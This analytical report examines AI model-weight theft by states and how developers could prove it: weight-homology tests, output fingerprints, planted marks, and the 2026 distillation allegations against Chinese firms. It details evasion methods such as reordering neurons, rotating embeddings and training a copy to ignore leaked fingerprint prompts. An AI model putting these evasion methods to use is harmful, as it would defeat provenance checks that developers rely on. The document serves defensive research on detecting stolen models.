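A state can legally download, for free, a model nearly as good as the best commercial ones. This is a serious objection to the idea that states would take great risks to steal weights, and it has grown stronger since 2023. That year, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a composite of four benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, matching the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

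Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI put the average at four months between January and May 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The private tests are probably the better guide for a state that plans to use a model on its own problems.

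A delay of even ten months hardly matters for summarising reports or translating, and no sensible government would risk sanctions to avoid it. A few months matter more in cyber operations, where an attacker wants to find a flaw before the defenders' models do, and in AI research, where each improvement can speed up the next.

All these estimates also compare open-weight models with models that companies have released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An intruder inside a developer's systems can steal a model before its release. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another four months to match it, the thief starts seven months ahead of anything it could download. If the developer never releases the model, the thief's lead depends only on how soon others can build something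 as good.

That lead shrinks as the free models improve, and in this example a single theft would be worth little after seven months. A state with lasting access could renew its lead by stealing the next model. As the gap narrows, the value of stealing weights depends more on doing it repeatedly, and a state that plans to steal again has the most to lose from being discovered.

Open-weight models would also make such a state's secret easier to keep. During the Second World War, Britain had to invent a spy, Boniface, to hide that its intelligence came from decrypted Enigma messages. A government today can download a fairly capable open-weight model, announce that its ministries use it, and attribute the stolen model's output to it.

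## If a suspect model's weights can be inspected, can copying be proved?

A government can plausibly pass off a stolen model as a free one as long as no outsider sees its weights. If an investigator obtained them, a white-box test, which inspects a model's weights or internal activity, would probably expose the copy. Researchers have built several such tests, mostly to check whether one published model descends from another. The best make almost no errors on public models, but the developers of those models seldom try to disguise their origins.

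### Why independently trained models have unrelated weights

A developer starts training by setting the network's weights to random numbers, then adjusts them gradually until the model predicts text well. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they use the same design and data. A network's basic units, called neurons, have no natural order, so a vast number of arrangements can do the same job. The neuron that helps recognise French might be number 12 in one model and number 9,000 in another.

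Training hardly changes this arrangement. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain that rearranging a network leaves its answers unchanged, and therefore its errors too. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so it doesn't favor one arrangement over another. The argument is exact only for some training procedures, but their experiments suggest it nearly holds for the common ones. A copy therefore keeps the original's arrangement, even after a thief trains it further.

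An examiner can compare a million weights from one model with those in the same positions in another. If the models are unrelated, the correlation between the two lists will differ from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. A correlation of 0.1 is 100 times larger, and the probability of unrelated models reaching it by chance is less than one in 10 to the power of 2,000. This is true even though 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, since one list then predicts only 1 per cent of the variation in the other.

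That calculation assumes the weights are independent of one another, which is not quite true, so researchers also check it by experiment. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. They applied four tests at four points in training. Each test gave a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least that strong if the models were unrelated. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random starts on two datasets, and found a match only between models with the same start.

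Zhu and colleagues shuffle the neurons of one model many times to get p-values without assuming that weights are independent. If the models are unrelated, the true order should resemble the other model no more than the shuffled orders do. If the true order is a closer match than all of 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 0.01, and a faster variant can reach far smaller values. They tested the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models of one design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values too small for ordinary software to store.

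### How reordering neurons hides a copy

A thief can defeat the simplest comparisons by reordering the neurons. For example, a layer might have three neurons that multiply their input by 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4. The next layer multiplies their results by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.7 and adds them up, so an input of 1 gives 0.45 − 0.02 − 0.28 = 0.15. If the thief moves the third neuron to the front, along with both its weights, the lists become 0.4, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.7, 0.5, 0.1, but the total is still 0.15. An examiner who compares the first list with its old version, position by position, finds a correlation of −0.5 instead of the 1 that an unaltered copy would give.

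A thief can reorder a model's neurons without any training and without reducing its quality. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 10 to the power of 35,659 possible orders, so nobody can try them all. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues shuffled Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in three ways at once and compared the weights directly with the originals. The similarity fell to 0.04, compared with 1 for an untouched copy.

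An examiner can undo the shuffling by pairing each neuron with the most similar one in the other model. Standard algorithms do this quickly, but they always produce some pairing, even for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues found a way to check whether a pairing reflects a real relationship between the models. In most current models, many neurons have two sets of incoming weights, and a thief who moves a neuron has to move both sets together. The researchers pair the neurons once using each set, and the two pairings agree if the models are related but not if they are unrelated. The check still worked after they replaced single layers of a copy with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the old.

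### Two tests that use only the weights

Zhang and Goldstein begin with the embeddings, a table that gives each token a list of n numbers. Call the original's table E and the suspect's E′. They compute the rotation that best lines up the two tables, Ũ = Ortho(E′ᵀE), where "Ortho" keeps the rotation and discards any stretching. They then look for the reordering P that comes closest to this rotation, and measure the agreement as c = Tr(PŨᵀ), which can be at most n. For unrelated models, Ũ is a random rotation, and the probability of such good agreement by chance is roughly

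p = n! × exp(−c²/2).

The exponential gives the chance for one particular order, and n! accounts for the examiner having picked the best of all n! orders.

They tested the method on a small Qwen model from Alibaba with n = 896, for which c has to exceed about 102 to show a link. They deleted the model's embeddings, gave it a different vocabulary and retrained it. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, below the threshold. After 3.3 billion it was 180, and after 12 billion it was 326, for a p-value of 10^−20,806. More training made the link clearer, presumably because the rest of the network, which came from the original, pushed the new embeddings back into the old arrangement.

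On LeaFBench, a public benchmark of related and unrelated models, the method made no errors. But if a capable thief disguises the embeddings with a general rotation instead of a reordering, the first step may find nothing, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some disguises might escape their current methods altogether. A failed match is therefore weak evidence of innocence when the suspect had the skill and a reason to hide the copy.

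Another method, *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025), does not need to pair neurons. It takes two matrices from each of a model's first eight layers, the query weights W_Q and the key weights W_K, which together determine how strongly the model attends to each earlier word. It keeps the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. Both measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in particular directions. Reordering turns the first product into P(W_Q W_Kᵀ)Pᵀ, which renumbers the directions without changing the singular values, and it leaves the second product unchanged.

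The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers, after rescaling. SELF treats any distance below 24 as a match. Reordering the weights of OPT-1.3B produced a model 0.005 from the original. Unrelated models were at least 34.5 apart. The hardest descendant to match, a version of Llama 2 with most of its weights removed, was 23.3 from the original, just under the limit.

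On LeaFBench, SELF classified 99.6 per cent of pairs correctly. With the limit set so that it wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it found 97.9 per cent of related pairs. The researchers chose a limit of 24 because it gave the best accuracy on this benchmark, so SELF might do slightly worse on unfamiliar models. Any limit between 22 and 26 would have given more than 99 per cent accuracy. SELF failed mainly on a model that contained only a small share of another model's weights.

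### Two tests that run the model

AttnDiff, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, compares how two models react to a small change in a sentence. The researchers wrote 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each prompt they record the attention map A, which shows how much the model draws on each earlier word, and subtract one map of the pair from the other. They keep the three largest singular values of each difference and collect them in a table F, with one row per pair of prompts. The score is

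CKA = tr(KK′) / √(tr(KK) × tr(K′K′)),

where K = FFᵀ for the original and K′ = F′F′ᵀ for the suspect, both adjusted to remove averages. K records which prompts affect a model in similar ways, so the score approaches 1 when both models group the prompts alike.

With a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff found all 36 Llama 2 7B descendants in the test but wrongly flagged eight of the 33 unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight descendants.

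Tang and colleagues got much worse results from AttnDiff. They compared 14 source models with 56 candidates, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, AttnDiff recognised every related pair but also linked 480 of the unrelated pairs. One likely cause is that the CKA score runs too high when there are few prompts and many measurements per prompt. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 with 200 prompts and 8,192 measurements per prompt. Another likely cause is that models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and wrote their own prompt pairs for AttnDiff, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, AttnDiff is a poor basis for an accusation because its results depend so much on the choice of prompts and models.

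Their own method follows a prompt through the network. Each layer l receives a list of numbers, h_l, and passes on a changed list, h_{l+1}. The researchers record the relative size of the change, ρ = ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖; how much ρ differs from its value at the previous layer; and the distance from the starting list, ‖h_{l+1} − h_0‖. All three measurements use only lengths, which do not depend on the order of the neurons. The researchers rescale the measurements, average the similarity between the two models over 200 prompts, and count 0.5 or more as a match. The method made no errors on the same 770 pairs.

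They also simulated a thief who knows the method and retrains the model to evade it. The similarity fell almost to −1 on the thief's own prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret prompts.

Llemma, a mathematics model, shows how well the methods survive further training. Its makers started from Code Llama, which Meta had trained from Llama 2, and the two rounds of training together added at least 700 billion tokens. Zhang and Goldstein did not report a result for Llemma.

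| Method | Llemma compared with Llama 2 | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.51 | 0.5 or more |
| Zhu and colleagues' test | p-value below 10 to the power of −307 | A very small p-value |
| SELF | Distance of 12.7 | Below 24 |
| AttnDiff | 0.986 | 0.25 to 0.9, depending on the errors one accepts |
| Computational trajectories | 0.9995 | 0.5 or more |

### A match shows shared ancestry

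These p-values rule out coincidence, but a match can have other innocent explanations. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral in 2024, shares ancestry with Llama 2 70B. Meta had published Llama 2 for others to build on, so Mistral had not stolen it. Two developers' models would also match if they started from the same public model, or even from the same random numbers. Someone in the laboratory might also have mixed up two files, which is far more likely than a chance match with odds of one in 10 to the power of 20,806.

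A frontier developer that trained its model from scratch and never released the weights can rule out most of these explanations. It might still have to show which model came first, since a suspect could claim to be the victim. Zhang and Goldstein say their method cannot yet determine which model descends from which, so the developer would need dated backups or training records.

An accuser could also fake a match. In the SELF experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked HuRef, an older method that runs both models on chosen text. They searched for text that would make Llama 2 7B look like an unrelated Qwen model, and raised the similarity from 28 to 95 per cent in 100 rounds. Keeping the prompts secret stops a thief from preparing for such a test, but it also lets a dishonest owner choose prompts that produce a match. A neutral examiner could choose the prompts after receiving both models,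 or use a test that needs only the weights.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In June 2024, a GitHub user accused the makers of Llama3-V, a model that interprets images, of taking much of their work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from China. Zhang and Goldstein describe the most striking evidence, which came from prompting the model instead of inspecting its weights. Testers showed Llama3-V characters from a rare ancient Chinese script and checked whether it gave the same modern equivalents as MiniCPM.

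Few developers would have trained a model on that script, so a shared ability to read it is suspicious. It is weaker evidence than a match between weights, though, because Llama3-V could have learned the script from the same data or from MiniCPM's answers. The matter was largely settled when two of the three students behind Llama3-V apologised, saying that the third had written the code, and the team withdrew the model.

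### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei has admitted nothing in a similar dispute. On June 30, 2025 it released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. On July 4 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleging that Huawei had "upcycled" Pangu from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5 14B. Upcycling means starting a larger model from a smaller one's weights and then training it further.

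Rather than compare individual weights, they calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in four attention matrices in each layer. This gave four curves running from the first layer to the last, which they rescaled and correlated with the same curves from other models. For Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. To test the method, they also checked a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models, and its curves resembled its parent's too.

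Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said that it had made key innovations in the design and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The accuser, an unnamed person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica (zhangxinyue, 2025), also pointed to a 2024 copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice shows that Huawei reused code, but a developer can reuse code without copying weights. The analysis later disappeared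 from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

The method's main weakness is that it uses very little data. A correlation of 0.1 across a million weights is overwhelming evidence of a relationship because chance alone gives about 0.001. Yoon and colleagues have only one number per layer, and with 50 layers chance would give about 0.14 even if the layers were independent. The layers are not independent, because the spread of the weights tends to change gradually from one to the next, and any two smooth curves can easily look alike. That probably explains why apparently unrelated models so often score 0.3 to 0.7. Some pairs within the Qwen family reach 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared training methods. If similar methods can produce 0.9 without copying, a score of 0.927 is not very unusual.

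The method was 99.6 per cent accurate when Zhang and Goldstein ran it on LeaFBench. But they note that the benchmark leaves out some kinds of descendant, including enlarged models, which is what HonestAGI alleged Pangu to be. They listed Pangu as a model "of unclear origin" and warned against using their own method for direct accusations. The correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it did not prove copying. Both companies have published their weights, so other researchers can apply stronger tests.

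### When the suspect keeps the weights

Every white-box test needs the suspect model's weights or a view of its internal activity. These are easy to get for an open-weight model, and a court may be able to order a company to let an expert examine a private one. But a state that runs a stolen model in secret will not hand over the weights, and the developer has no court that could force it to. The developer therefore gets no result, however accurate the test is.

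The developer could inspect the suspect model's weights if a defector or an intelligence service brought out a copy. Part of the file might be enough, because Zhang and Goldstein's test compares one pair of matrices at a time and often needs only the embeddings. Without even that much, the developer can test the model only by sending it prompts, if it can reach the model at all.

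## What can be learned by only asking a suspect model questions?

A black-box test uses only a suspect model's replies, so a developer can run one on any service that accepts its prompts. But replies contain far less information than weights, and whoever runs the service controls what the model receives and sends back. The developer can look for an accidental fingerprint or, if it prepared before the theft, a planted mark.

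### Shared wrong answers

Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, since any two good models will correctly name the capital of France. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test based on such mistakes. The researchers start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public exam-style benchmark, and keep 40 for each original model. The original must answer each of these wrongly, prefer its wrong answer by a clear margin, and choose the same answer when the four options are reordered. Unrelated models must rarely choose that answer. The researchers call the set of questions that a model answers in a given way a "decision region", and expect a copy to inherit the original's regions, including its errors.

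The examiner asks the suspect all 40 questions with the options in four different orders, and calculates the share of the 160 replies that match the original model's answer. In one example, a Qwen2.5 model and its instruction-following version agreed on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately trained Qwen model agreed with the original on 10, about as many as guessing would give. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap narrowed to 32 matches against 21.

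The researchers then compared 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of public models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated pairs, Stemma recognised 86 of the 98 related ones, while the best of four rival black-box tests recognised 19. Tang and colleagues' white-box test made no errors on the same number of pairs, so an examiner loses accuracy by not seeing inside the model. Stemma also assumes that the service's operator does not try to evade the test. Its inventors advise against accusing anyone on the score alone.

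A false positive rate of 1 per cent is low for testing a single suspect, but false matches become likely when a developer tests many services. If it tests 100 unrelated services, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

### Searching a long list of candidates

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this problem by testing all of a suspect model's possible ancestors together. In one version, every model predicts the next token of 100,000 unfinished sentences, and the researchers measure how often each candidate disagrees with the suspect. They then test whether the closest candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally distant. If it is, they move it into a "provenance set" and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when chance could explain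 the differences among the remaining candidates.

This method was tested on 455 small public models. When a list of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set of suspected ancestors included both 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 members on average. Methods that tested each candidate separately wrongly identified more models as ancestors as the list grew.

With enough prompts, the procedure guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance that the set contains every true ancestor. An accused company would care more about the opposite error, in which the set includes an unrelated model. The procedure provably avoids this error only if every true ancestor is clearly closer to the suspect than every unrelated model.

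### Models that are alike because their data was alike

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *TokenPrint* that that condition can fail. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded each model's 20 most probable next tokens. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens on either. If two lists share ten tokens, they contain 30 different tokens in total, so the score is 10/30, or 0.33.

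Models with no documented relationship scored 0.22 on average, and models fine-tuned from a published base scored 0.39 against that base. Models that shared no weights but had trained on identical data scored 0.48. The last two averages come from only three pairs each, but the same effect appeared in models from other organisations that had used the same data. A high score could therefore mean that one company stole from another, or that both collected much the same text.

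TokenPrint also had trouble identifying a model's exact parent. For five models that DeepSeek had built on published Qwen and Llama models, the true base was always among the two closest candidates but ranked first only once. The researchers conclude that outputs cannot reliably show exactly which model another was built from, and recommend using the score to narrow a list of candidates.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, likewise found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Their test avoids this problem by using the order of the original model's training texts, which developers normally shuffle. A model remembers later texts slightly better, so the examiner measures the probability the suspect gives each text and correlates it with the text's place in the order. A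 rival model trained on the same texts in a different order should show no correlation.

The correlation is tiny even for a true copy, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. An unrelated model could easily reach a correlation of 0.01 by chance on 10,000 texts, but on a million texts it would do so only about once in 10^23 tries. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for 35 of 41 public descendants of two model families. The three weakest results came from models that further training had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

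This is probably the best black-box fingerprint for a developer that has kept its training records, because the training order is random and a rival would have no reason to use the same one. But the makers of those 41 models had not tried to hide anything. The test works best when the service reveals the probabilities of chosen texts, although rough estimates from ordinary replies also gave low p-values.

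### How a developer plants a mark

To plant a mark, a developer typically picks secret prompts and an unlikely reply to each. It trains the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples, until the model gives the secret replies to the secret prompts and otherwise behaves normally. To check a suspect model later, the developer sends it a secret prompt and looks for the secret reply. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) counts a match if the model's reply begins with the secret text.

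Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the idea in *ForgetMark* by training a model not to give certain answers. They had GPT-4 write 500 natural-sounding prompts and kept the 100 that the model answered most consistently. They then trained the model to stop giving those answers, adding nine ordinary examples for each secret prompt to protect its other abilities. Average accuracy on 18 standard tasks fell from 64.0 to 63.1 per cent. A suspect model's reply to a secret prompt counts as a hit when it has almost nothing in common with the original answer.

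At first, all 100 prompts produced hits. Further training on ordinary conversations gradually restored a marked model's forgotten answers, and the hit rate fell to 82 per cent after 1,000 steps, 55 per cent after 5,000 and 18 per cent after 20,000. This training was not meant to remove the mark, so a thief who adapts a stolen model to a new job might erase most of the mark without knowing it exists.

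A hit under this scheme is also weaker evidence than an unlikely secret reply. A model may fail to give an answer because it never knew the answer, or because the service refused the question. The researchers set their thresholds so that the unmarked models they tried gave almost no false positives, but a less knowledgeable model or a stricter service might give more.

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses 100 ordinary news texts as the mark. The model partly memorises them, so it gives their exact wording more probability than slightly altered versions. When the test was set to flag 5 per cent of texts the model had never seen, it recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the planted ones. It should therefore flag about five of the 100 texts in an unmarked model and at least 97 in a marked one. However, the examiner needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which services often hide.

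An intruder who takes a version saved before the developer planted a mark gets an unmarked model. By contrast, the developer can build a fingerprint test after it begins to suspect a theft.

### What a hit and a miss are worth

Suppose a developer has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model would give each secret reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability that such a model scores five hits is

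252 × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹³,

or 2.5 in 10 trillion, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five prompts from ten. That is small enough to overcome almost any initial doubt. Suppose the developer had put the chance that this service ran a stolen copy at one in a million, and the chance that a stolen copy would still produce five hits at one in ten. The odds in favour of theft over coincidence would now be about 400,000 to 1.

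A match can also have innocent explanations other than coincidence. An employee may have leaked the secret pairs, which then ended up in somebody else's training data. The suspect service may secretly forward its customers' prompts to the original model, in which case every mark would work. The developer can check for that by searching its own logs for the secret prompts. Distillation can also pass on some marks. These explanations are all far more likely than a coincidence, which has a probability of 2.5 in 10 trillion, so they determine how confident the developer can be that its weights were stolen.

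A result of no hits is much less informative. Suppose the developer puts the probability that the service runs a stolen copy at 10 per cent, and call r the probability that a thief would have removed or blocked all the marks. If surviving marks would certainly produce a hit, and an unrelated model almost never does, the probability of theft after ten misses is

0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9).

| Probability that a thief would have removed or blocked the marks | Probability of theft after no hits, starting from 10 per cent |
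|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.9 per cent |

If a developer asks a suspect model ten questions designed to reveal hidden marks and none appear, that almost rules out theft by a careless thief. But if the thief would have removed or suppressed the marks 90 per cent of the time, the ten misses lower the probability that the model was stolen only from 10 to about 9 per cent.

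### Ten schemes against a hostile host

For a capable thief, r may be very high. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on ten published schemes, eight that used planted marks and two that used existing fingerprints. The paper assumes a thief who has the weights and knows which scheme the developer used, but does not know the secret prompts and has no equally good model to use instead. For eight of the ten schemes, every test prompt failed to identify the model. For the other two, 94 and 65 per cent failed. The models remained useful to ordinary customers.

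The developer can improve on the last two figures by sending more than one prompt. If prompts fail independently, ten of them would produce at least one hit 46 per cent of the time when the failure rate is 94 per cent, and 99 per cent of the time when it is 65 per cent. An unrelated model would also produce at least one hit about 1 per cent of the time in the example above, so a single hit would justify more testing but not yet an accusation.

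The scheme that held up best, with 65 per cent of prompts failing, uses a statistical pattern across all the model's answers on a chosen subject instead of fixed replies. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) examined a mark of this type that appears when the model writes in French. At each step, a secret key puts a quarter of all tokens on a "green" list, and the developer trains the model to favour them. Without the mark, 1,000 tokens of French should include about 250 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 13.7. A count of 300 is 3.65 standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 7,600 tries. The developer can collect as many replies as it likes for this test.

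The mark only slightly reduced a model's accuracy on a French benchmark, from 0.64 to 0.61, but it roughly halved an AI judge's average rating of the model's French stories, from 7.76 to 3.73. Weakening the mark improved the writing but made detection harder. Hwang and colleagues got a better balance by favouring a green token only when the model already gave it almost the same probability as its top choice. They designed this mark to survive ordinary changes, such as compression and further training, but not a thief's deliberate attempts to remove it.

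Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put the mark in the structure of the conclusions to a model's replies. When the marked model answers a mathematics question, for example, its last sentence tends to relate the calculation to the result in one of several secret ways. Each relation can be worded in many ways, so rewording a reply does not necessarily remove the mark. The developer asks 100 ordinary questions and counts the model as marked if more than 22 conclusions fit. The researchers estimated that an unmarked model's replies fit at most 2.95 per cent of the time, and chose the threshold to keep false positives below 1 in 1,000. They detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and condition they tried, including some with altered prompts or replies.

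Other designs also try to tolerate interference. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reconstructs a hidden signature from many replies, so it can still work when some of them fail. *iSeal* (2025) keeps part of the secret outside the model, where a thief with the weights cannot find it, and accepts replies that resemble the expected text without matching it exactly.

These designs may lower r, but a developer can't yet assume that they do. Sun and colleagues chose which attacks to test their own scheme against, and the largest model they used had about 7 billion weights. Many of the schemes that Nasery and colleagues defeated had also passed their own designers' tests.

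### Public models, filtered services and models out of reach

How much a developer can learn also depends on how it accesses the suspect. If the suspect's weights are public, the developer can run the model on its own machines, where no operator sees the prompts or changes the replies. White-box tests are stronger then, so questions are mainly useful as a quick first check. Stemma takes about four and a half minutes to prepare for an original model and 38 seconds to test a suspect. A negative result still proves little, because the thief could have removed a mark before publishing the model.

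When a model is available only through a service, the operator may interfere with the test, and even an honest operator can weaken the signal. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) add text to multiple-choice questions to push the original model towards an answer it would otherwise reject. When they tried the questions through OpenRouter, which provides access to many developers' models, the original, Llama 3 8B, gave the expected answer only 29 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the closest of three unrelated models. The method still ranked the original first, but with about 20 questions, the gap was three or four answers.

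Testing a service can also reveal the secret prompts to whoever runs it. In another experiment, the same researchers simulated a thief who had learned half of the prompts and trained the model to ignore them. Hits on the leaked prompts eventually fell to zero, but in the two most robust versions of the method, at least 70 per cent of the prompts that had stayed secret still worked. A developer that sends its whole list to a suspicious service may therefore have no secret prompts left for the next test. *AdaptPrint* (2026) avoids a fixed list by using the suspect model's replies to create new questions.

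If a government runs a stolen model only for its own staff, the developer cannot ask the model anything. The developer doesn't get even the weak evidence of ten misses, so an initial estimate of a 10 per cent chance of theft stays at 10 per cent.

The developer might still come across text that the hidden model wrote, perhaps in posts from a propaganda account. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a second test for this. The developer repeats the last part of the original's training several times with the texts in a different order, then checks whether the suspicious text is more probable under the original than under these near-copies. With very small models, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For a model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.0014, though the results varied widely.

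However, the small-model test stopped working once the simulated thief had trained the copy on about 1 per cent as many documents as the original was trained on. To use the test, the developer also needs the text and a reason to suspect it.

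## How could stolen weights be told apart from distillation, a leaked recipe or independent work?

A developer that finds that its model strongly resembles a rival's still has to work out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the rival trained on answers from the public service, the developer can close accounts and check its customers more carefully. If someone copied the weights, the developer has to find an intruder or a disloyal employee who may still have access. The legal position differs too. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets, but in June 2026 American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

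### Five explanations for a resemblance

The most direct explanation for a rival model's resemblance to the developer's is that the rival stole the weights and runs them under a new name, perhaps after further training. It might instead keep the stolen model hidden and train its own model on that model's answers. Distillation through the developer's public service would give much the same result without stealing the weights. The rival could also have got the recipe from a leak or from people it hired, then trained its own model from scratch. Or the two developers may have worked independently on much the same data.

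Distillation is not always improper. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that it is now a common way to create synthetic training data and that people largely accept it when researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor.

The table shows what we would expect to find under each explanation. The entries are inferences from how each one would work, assuming that a rival training its own model starts from its own random weights.

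| Explanation | Weights | Planted marks | Account records | Model misnames itself | Release timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights reused | Match the original's | Present unless the thief removed them | No trace | Likely at first, but easy to correct | Possibly soon after the theft, even before the original's release |
| Stolen weights as a private teacher | Unrelated | Marks that affect ordinary answers may pass on; secret replies probably not | No trace | Possible if the thief does not filter the answers | At least one training run after the theft, possibly before the original's release |
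| Distillation through the public service | Unrelated | As for a private teacher, plus any watermark the service adds | Very many requests, perhaps through proxies | Possible if the rival does not filter the answers | At least one training run after the original's release |
| Leaked recipe or hired staff | Unrelated | None | No trace, though file transfers or departures may show | Possible, from chatbot answers on the web | A full training run after the leak or the hiring |
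| Independent work on shared data | Unrelated | None | No trace | Possible, from chatbot answers on the web | No link to the original |

Of these explanations, only reused weights would be expected to produce a match in a white-box test, which examines the models' weights directly. A developer that can get the rival's weights can therefore often tell whether its own were reused. It is much harder to detect a rival that privately ran a stolen model and trained a new one on its outputs, because neither the new model's weights nor the developer's account records would show it.

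Timing helps most when the rival's model resembles one that the developer has not yet released. Nobody can distil an unreleased model through a public service, so theft or a leaked recipe becomes a much better explanation.

A model that calls itself by a competitor's name is only weak evidence of copying, because any developer that collects web text will pick up some chatbot answers. A careful rival can also filter the name out. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports an allegation that the Chinese developer MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, the answers MiniMax collected would already have carried its own name.

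### The distillation allegations of 2026

Suspicions of distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, three American developers made accusations. OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as Mahmood later told the committee. Google reported about 100,000 queries aimed at its Gemini models (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

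In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger allegation against Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. According to The Standard's report on the letter, the alleged campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

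| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities it sought | How Anthropic made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
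| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning | Attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory |

The entry on the abilities Alibaba sought comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter.

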